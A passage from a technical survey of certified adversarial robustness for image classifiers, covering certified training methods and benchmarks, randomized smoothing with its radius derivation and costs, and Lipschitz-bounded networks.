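Training on intervals produces networks whose intervals are nearly exact. In the network trained this way for radius 2/255, only about 1% of the neurons were undecided between active and inactive around a typical image. This severely restricts what the network can compute. Its clean accuracy was 67.49%, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

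### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with a tighter bound often produces a worse network than training with a looser one, even though the tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich called this the paradox of certified training in 2022 and attributed it to two properties of the tighter bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity.

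CROWN's original rule for undecided ReLUs is discontinuous. It sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. With l = −1, a change in u from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the lower line from z to 0, and its value at z = −1 jumps from −1 to 0. A tiny change to the weights can therefore change the loss abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Intervals have no such switch and change continuously with the weights.

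Sensitivity is how strongly and irregularly the bound changes when the weights change. In a straight-line relaxation, the slopes depend on l and u, which depend on the weights of all earlier layers. The program multiplies these slopes together layer after layer, which makes the bound a complicated function of the weights that is hard to minimise.

The paradox is also less strange because a bound that is loose on an ordinary network may not be loose on a network trained with it. Interval training tightens its own bounds, but training on other relaxations does not have this effect, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

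The case for loose bounds such as plain intervals also depends on the radius, and is strong at large radii but much weaker at small ones. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes intervals for the inner layers and straight-line bounds for the output. Mao and colleagues compared it with plain intervals under equal training conditions on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Kaulen and colleagues later used an optimiser to choose how much weight to give the straight-line bounds. The best settings gave them substantial weight at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255.

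### Mixing attacks with intervals

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and intervals overestimate it, so combining the two may give a closer estimate than either alone. COLT, published by Balunović and Vechev in 2020, was an early attempt at this. It computes a zonotope that contains all the values that can reach an inner layer, uses an attack to search the zonotope for a point with high loss, and trains the remaining layers to classify that point correctly.

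SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues published in 2023, computes the interval loss for only a small box inside the permitted region. An attack first looks for a harmful point, and the program then draws the box around it. For a permitted radius of 2/255, the best setting that Mao and colleagues found used boxes with a radius of 0.3/255. For 8/255, the boxes had to be much larger, at 70% of the full radius.

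TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network in two and uses intervals for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. Training is slow because TAPS needs a separate attack for every class. At radius 2/255, it takes about 31 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours for intervals alone. STAPS adds SABR's small boxes to TAPS.

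MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues published in 2024, is simpler. It computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

(1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval

Mao and colleagues set α to 0.01 at radius 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, a 1% weight on the interval loss was enough to raise certified accuracy from about zero to 64.41%.

In all of these methods, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness for any image. The final certificates are unaffected, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately, but that check becomes harder. For the interval-trained network at 2/255, intervals alone certified 54.22% of the test images, and a complete verifier raised this only to 55.99%. For MTL-IBP, intervals certified 0.62%, CROWN-IBP bounds 23.31% and the complete verifier 64.41%. Almost the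 entire gain over interval training therefore depends on a verifier that takes a lot of computation, which is a drawback for anyone who needs to certify many inputs quickly.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network that adversarial training has made robust but that is practically impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains a student network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast proposed AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in the weighted average with a loss that trains the student, when shown an attacked image, to match the class probabilities the teacher assigns to the clean one. If the teacher gives 80% to "cat" and 15% to "dog", the ideal gap between the student's two scores is log(0.80/0.15), or about 1.7. With the label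 "cat" alone, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

### What remained of the claimed advantages

Researchers had usually compared new methods with figures copied from older papers, although training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, gave them the same architecture and verifier, and tuned each one's settings. They also found that several published programs incorrectly handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer. The older papers had reported the best of three runs, whereas CTBench used one random seed throughout.

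Most methods improved, and the oldest often improved most. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method's lead over interval bound propagation shrank from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. A clear advantage remained at 2/255, though it fell from 10.4 points to 8.4.

Kaulen and colleagues object that even this comparison depends on one setting per method. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and CTBench often favoured certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials for each method and radius and compared the best trade-offs found. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. At 8/255, each of the four methods they examined, including plain intervals from 2018, produced some of the best trade-offs, and they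 conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The results in the pre-CTBench and CTBench columns have since been superseded. In the last column, the figures for the first four methods at each radius come from Kaulen and colleagues, using whichever of two listed settings had the higher certified accuracy, and those for CC-Dist and AD-CERT come from Melis and colleagues.

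| Radius | Method | Before CTBench | CTBench, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | – | – | 79.21 / 65.08 |
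| 8/255 | Intervals | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | – | – | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | – | – | 53.69 / 35.84 |

At 8/255, no method in the table certifies much more than a third of the test images. SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how much it can stretch distances, certifies 40.39% with 54.84% clean accuracy, so the limit near 36% comes from this family of methods rather than from the task. But the six methods tested in CTBench tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 766 if their failures had been independent.

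These figures are probably all somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at both radii with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and the test results were almost always worse. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

The comparison between CC-Dist and AD-CERT shows that such rankings are still fragile. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap, so using the same settings for both methods may not make the comparison fair.

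### Variance across random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much certified accuracy depends on the seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They also trained ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

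The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, including the one that introduced SABR. Those improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao concluded that many of the claimed gains are unconvincing.

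The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the papers they criticise mostly train networks for certification, which makes the outcome much more stable. Mao and colleagues trained each of their certified methods with three seeds. On MNIST at radius 0.3, more than forty times the 0.007 used in the seed study, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.21 points. On CIFAR-10 it was between 0.09 and 0.68 points. In the seed study, the average share of MNIST images certified also fell steeply around the chosen radius, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in the radius to which each network's robustness can be proved can change whether many images are certified.

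Even the smaller spread is large enough to undermine many recent claims. De Palma lists the gains of several earlier methods and notes that they rest on single-seed results. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.48 points. Chance could easily produce that lead if AD-CERT varies between seeds as much as MTL-IBP did in CTBench, where the standard deviation was 0.37. At 8/255 the lead is 0.32 points, and Melis and colleagues report a second AD-CERT result with the same settings that was 0.24 points lower than the first. Differences this small cannot establish which method is better. But the advantage of MTL-IBP over intervals at 2/255 averages 8.7 points over three seeds, which is far too large to be due to chance.

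A certificate applies to one trained network, so it remains valid even if that network came from a lucky seed. Choosing the best of ten seeds is still risky if the aim is to certify a high share of new images. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, though having only 50 images in each half can itself weaken a correlation.

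## Randomized smoothing: certificates from noisy votes, 2018 to 2026

Verifiers are often too slow for large networks and need new rules for each new kind of layer. Randomized smoothing needs neither the weights nor the architecture. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The share of votes for the winning class determines a certified radius. The certificate applies to the classifier defined by this vote, not to the original one.

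Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + e) = c) is largest, with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise that shifts each value of the image independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes x by a small δ, the noisy copies of x + δ have almost the same distribution as the noisy copies of x. So f must return each class in nearly the same proportion for both, even if its output changes sharply between nearby points.

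### From differential privacy to a tight radius

Several groups had used noisy votes as a defence without proving anything about them. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues supplied a proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database, requires enough random noise that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any published result.

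Lecuyer and colleagues treated the pixels of an image as the records. If a permitted change can multiply or divide the probability of any class by at most k, the top class stays on top when its probability is more than k² times that of the runner-up. (Gaussian noise also requires a small additive term, omitted here.) Their system, PixelDP, protects individual predictions, whereas earlier uses of differential privacy in machine learning protected the training data. PixelDP was the first certified defence for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

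Li and colleagues soon proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both results were loose, meaning that g is always more robust than they indicate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact ℓ2 radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class under noise, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If nothing is known about the other classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

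### Deriving the radius

Suppose a classifier f chooses between two classes, A and B, and returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of an input x. An attacker then adds a perturbation δ to x. Only p is known about f, so the proof must hold for the worst classifier that returns A for the same share of those copies.

1. Let S be the region of inputs that f assigns to A. It contains a share p of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, it contains as few of the noisy copies of x + δ as possible.
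2. To build this worst region, start with the points that are least likely as copies of x + δ relative to their likelihood as copies of x, and continue until the region contains the share p. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 on statistical tests, shows that no other region does better for the attacker.
3. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the two likelihoods at a point z is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at some distance t from x.
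4. Measured along δ, the noisy copies of x have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a share Φ(t/σ) of them lies within the region. Setting this equal to p gives t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).
5. The noisy copies of x + δ have mean ‖δ‖ along the same line. The share of them within the region is Φ((t − ‖δ‖)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
6. A keeps its majority as long as this share is above 1/2, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

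R is the largest radius provable from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same p and change its vote just beyond R. A later proof derives the same radius from a Lipschitz bound that smoothing provides.

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At worst, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share of votes for A to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to one half. If no other class gets more than 5% of the votes, the full formula gives a larger radius, 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can certify an input even when the top class has less than half the votes. With σ still 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, it gives a radius of 0.18, while the simplified formula gives no certificate.

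### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for that class. A standard confidence interval turns the count into a lower bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.001. The program returns the class and its radius if the bound is above 1/2, and abstains otherwise.

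A smoothing certificate is therefore a proof with a known limit on its failure rate. For any given input, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. That chance comes from the program's own random draws, so an attacker who cannot predict those draws cannot exploit it.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If the true probability of the top class is p, all n copies receive that class with probability pⁿ, so even a unanimous vote only establishes a lower bound of α^(1/n) on p. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even for a classifier that returns the same class for every input. With 10,000 samples the limit is 3.2σ.

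Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which took 0.15 seconds, and abstained when the top class did not clearly lead the runner-up. With σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images using 100 copies, 4% using 1,000 and 1% using 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate without leaving the certified radius by changing an image so that the top two classes each get close to half the votes. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but the program often finds no clear leader and abstains.

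### Results on ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at five ℓ2 radii. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) compiled these figures from earlier papers and their own experiments. DRT and Boosting combine several networks into one base classifier, and MACER trains a network to maximise its certified radius directly.

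| Method | Year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2018 | 16.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| MACER | 2020 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 2020 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| DRT | 2021 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Boosting | 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
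| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Each figure uses the best of several noise levels for that radius, so a row usually combines results from several classifiers. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Until 2022, most progress came from better training of the base classifier. Training only on clean images does not prepare a network for the noisy copies it has to classify, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier during training, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

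Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove the noise. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the same proof applies when f is the denoiser followed by the classifier. Early results were poor because the denoisers were not good enough.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover images from noise. During training it receives images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a depends on a setting called the timestep. For smoothing, they chose the timestep at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplied the noisy image by √a and ran the model once. They used publicly available models without retraining them.

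Image generators normally denoise in many small steps, adding a little noise each time. This gives sharper pictures but can introduce details that belong to another class, whereas a single step gives a blurrier image that is mostly faithful to the original. Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier reached 72.3% accuracy on images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% when the diffusion model had trained only on that noise level.

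At radius 0.5, the new system beat the previous best by 14 points, but at radius 3.0 it was 10 points behind DRT. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong. Their smaller number of samples, 10,000 per image, probably also contributed. With σ = 1, an image can be certified at radius 3.0 only if at most about 3 of 10,000 votes dissent (0.03%), whereas with 100,000 votes about 100 can dissent (0.1%).

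Papers since then have often reported improvements as relative gains. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If these are relative, an 8.6% gain on an accuracy of 60% would add about 5 percentage points.

### What smoothing costs

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. The noisy copies are independent, so many processors can share the work, but the total amount of computation stays the same. Larger base classifiers take longer. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through their combined model takes 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image, in batches of 32. Even if this is the time for a whole batch, 10,000 noisy copies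 take nearly eight minutes.

Noise also lowers accuracy. The classifier in that system is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. After smoothing, its accuracy on unaltered images is 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1. But larger radii need more noise, because the largest radius that can be certified is proportional to σ. At radius 0.5, the system certifies 71.1% of images with σ = 0.25 and 50.0% with σ = 1. At radius 1.0, it certifies none with σ = 0.25 and 42.0% with σ = 1.

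The method is much less useful for ℓ∞. A change of r in each of d values has an ℓ2 length of r√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this formula for Gaussian noise. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values. The radius of 0.64 in the example above covers a shift of 2.9 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 of a level on ImageNet.

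Certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet in this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the distance between black and white. The experiments in the table used a σ of at most 1.

Other kinds of noise do not automatically help. Hong and colleagues also list a noise distribution with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose ℓ∞ radius is λ·log(1/(2(1 − p_A))). This formula does not contain d, but the typical size of the noise in each value is roughly proportional to d·λ. Keeping the image equally recognisable as d grows therefore requires a smaller λ, which reduces the radius.

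Higher resolution can partly compensate. Cohen and colleagues note that a 224×224 image stays recognisable under more noise than a 56×56 version of it. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the larger image can tolerate about four times the σ, which gives about four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This argument only works if the classifier does not need the finer detail.

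Smoothing is competitive for ℓ∞ when both the image and the radius are small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43. The best CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues has 91.2% clean accuracy and certifies 65.5% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least as many at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The certified training method AD-CERT certifies slightly fewer, and its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. But the smoothed system used a classifier pretrained on a much larger collection of images, and each certificate takes about two minutes. Without the extra images, a smaller classifier certified 63.8% with 85.9% clean accuracy.

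### Choosing the noise for each input

The best σ varies from image to image, but the proof requires the noise around x and x + δ to have the same σ. If the program chooses σ from the input, an attacker who changes the input may also change σ, and the proof no longer applies. Some earlier methods solved this by storing regions with a fixed σ while the system was in use, so each result depended on earlier inputs.

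Sun, Mao and Vechev at ETH Zurich developed dual smoothing, which uses two votes. In the first, a smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which this choice cannot change. The second vote uses the chosen σ to determine the class and certify a radius for it. The final radius is the smaller of the two. If the first vote fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α − β. It is still pointwise, meaning it holds for each input separately.

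The extra vote adds about 60% to the computation. Splitting the usual error rate of 0.001 equally between the votes has little effect on the radius, since the maximum when all 100,000 samples agree drops only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains over earlier methods with input-dependent noise were 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75.

Hong and colleagues instead vary the noise between pixels, so that important pixels can receive less. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that allows larger changes to noisier pixels. The ordinary radius is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, so it depends on the pixel with the least noise. For a fixed noise pattern, this guarantee is also pointwise. If a network generates the pattern from the input, an attacker might again alter the noise. Hong and colleagues give a separate soundness proof for patterns chosen at certification.

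### Replacing the samples

The safest way to save computation is to stop sampling early when the votes are clear. Park and colleagues describe several such methods, which still calculate the radius from real votes and keep the pointwise guarantee. Larger savings have so far required a weaker guarantee.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. The method treats the network as approximately linear around the input, which gives an approximately Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise. It converts that distribution into one over class probabilities and samples from it, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the network. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

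Lin and colleagues say the method preserves formal guarantees and offer a theoretical justification. But their confidence interval covers sampling error within the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14 on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues also report larger certified accuracies than ordinary smoothing, especially for networks that never trained on noise. Since Cohen and colleagues' formula is already tight, gains beyond what more samples could provide suggest that the calculation overestimates the votes for the top class. Without a bound on the approximation error, the radius is best regarded as an estimate.

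Another approach trains a network to predict the result of the vote. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) does this without any guarantee. Its predicted radius exceeded the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. The sampled radius is a cautious lower bound, so some of these larger radii may still be correct, but the method provides no way to identify them.

Park and colleagues add a correction. Their network predicts the top class's share of the votes from a single pass on the clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and choose an offset that covers nearly all of the overestimates. The program subtracts this offset from each prediction, so a predicted share of 0.95 with an offset of 0.05 becomes 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing, and the method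 saves enough computation to make up for its training after about 100,000 inputs.

This guarantee limits how often the radius is too large across inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images, but for some particular inputs the radius may always be too large. The proof shows that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the radius, but the deployed system returns the prediction network's answer. If an attacker alters the image before the system receives it, the proof does not establish that the prediction network still agrees with the smoothed classifier.

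Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, address altered inputs with a method called ProxC. It replaces the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, the test approves a changed prediction in at most a share α of cases. This limit holds even if an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input, provided the original images come from the same source as the calibration images.

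On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70.1% of images, and ProxC approved 56.1%. ProxC's test needs one run of the network instead of 1,950, but the vote that determines the class takes another 50, so the total saving is a factor of 39. Falling back on ordinary smoothing whenever the test rejects an image raises the approval rate to 72.4% but reduces the saving to a factor of 2.4. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to any particular input or class. An attacker who finds one image on which the test fails could submit it repeatedly.

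In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) prove another kind of average guarantee. It bounds a smoothed classifier's expected error rate on new data, including data altered within a certified radius. The bound depends on the classifier's errors on the training set and the size of its weights. Jin and colleagues derive a training method from it, but it does not certify any individual prediction.

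### Average certified radius

Researchers often compare smoothing methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right for a tenth of them. At noise level σ, 100,000 unanimous votes certify each correct image at a radius of 3.8σ, so the average is 0.38σ. Because noise cannot change this classifier's answer, σ can be raised without limit, and at σ = 10 the average is 3.8.

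The average radius also gives too much weight to easy images. Raising the top class's share of the votes from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.25σ, although the second change may decide whether the image gets a certificate at all. Sun, Mao and colleagues found that existing training methods had improved the average while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard images. They then reached the best average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. The number of samples also affects the comparison, since taking ten times as many raises the radius certified by a unanimous vote from 3.2σ to 3.8σ for the same classifier.

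They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test images instead. For a given σ, an image's radius is at least R when p_A is at least Φ(R/σ), so readers can work out the certified accuracy at any radius and see whether a new method helps hard images or only easy ones.

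## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, 2017 to 2026

A large margin says little about robustness on its own, because the class scores may change slowly or very quickly as the input changes. A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly. A network F, which turns an input into a list of class scores, is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

with both lengths measured in ℓ2. Anyone who knows L can certify a prediction by running the network once, without a verifier or noisy copies. Since 2017, researchers have tried to build networks that have a small, known L and still classify well.

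### From margin to radius

Let M be the margin between the top class A and its closest rival B. An attacker adds a change δ to the input.

1. The list of scores moves by at most L·‖δ‖.
2. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower A's score and raise B's by the same amount t. This moves the list by √(t² + t²) = √2·t and reduces the margin by 2t. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 times the distance that the list moves.
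3. After the change, the margin is at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖. The same argument covers every other class, whose scores start further behind.

The prediction cannot change while this value is positive, which gives the certified radius

R = M / (L√2)

For L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, the radius is 0.34/1.414, or about 0.24. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score by 0.17 and raises the second-highest by 0.17. This moves the list of scores by about 0.24, and with L = 1 the input must move at least as far.

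Brau and colleagues plot a 1-Lipschitz network and the conventional network described earlier, a ResNet-56, around a CIFAR-10 image. The 1-Lipschitz network has a radius of about 0.24. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, thirty times that of the 1-Lipschitz network, but this margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula above, the ResNet-56's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100.

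### Why ordinary networks give useless bounds

Almost every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are an exception), but its value is unknown after training. The simplest upper bound is the product of its layers' constants. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

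The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. Szegedy and colleagues found a product of 790,000 for AlexNet, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000009.

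A better estimate of L would not help much, because the ResNet-56's prediction changes at a distance of 0.07 and no valid method can certify a larger distance.

Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so every layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any sequence of them. The product of the layers' constants therefore does not overestimate the constant of the sequence. The activation function can still cause an overestimate. A network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but copying x into x and −x stretches distances by √2, and adding the results can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the absolute value has a constant of 1.

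Anil, Lucas and Grosse therefore proposed in 2019 to sort values instead. MaxMin, the version that most of these networks use, takes a pair of values and returns both, with the larger one first. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a final layer can combine these into |x| without any layer having a Lipschitz constant above 1.

### Three ways to enforce the bound

The oldest method adds a penalty to the training loss. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with Parseval networks. For each weight matrix W, the penalty is

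(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. As Brau and colleagues show, gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is identical to a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces every singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997.

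During training, however, each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is only time for a few corrective steps. The matrices end up only close to orthogonal, which is not enough for a proof. If twenty layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, the product is about 2.65, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 may overstate the radius by that factor.

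Parameterization rules this out. The optimiser adjusts free parameters P, and a fixed formula converts P into weights with a constant of at most 1. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced the AOL layer, which rescales each column of P:

W = P·D, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)

The layer that adds and subtracts its two inputs, which made interval bounds grow in an earlier example, has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), so PᵀP has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The formula divides both columns by √2, which makes the matrix orthogonal. When a layer's columns are not perpendicular, the Lipschitz constant is still at most 1, but the layer shrinks some directions more than necessary.

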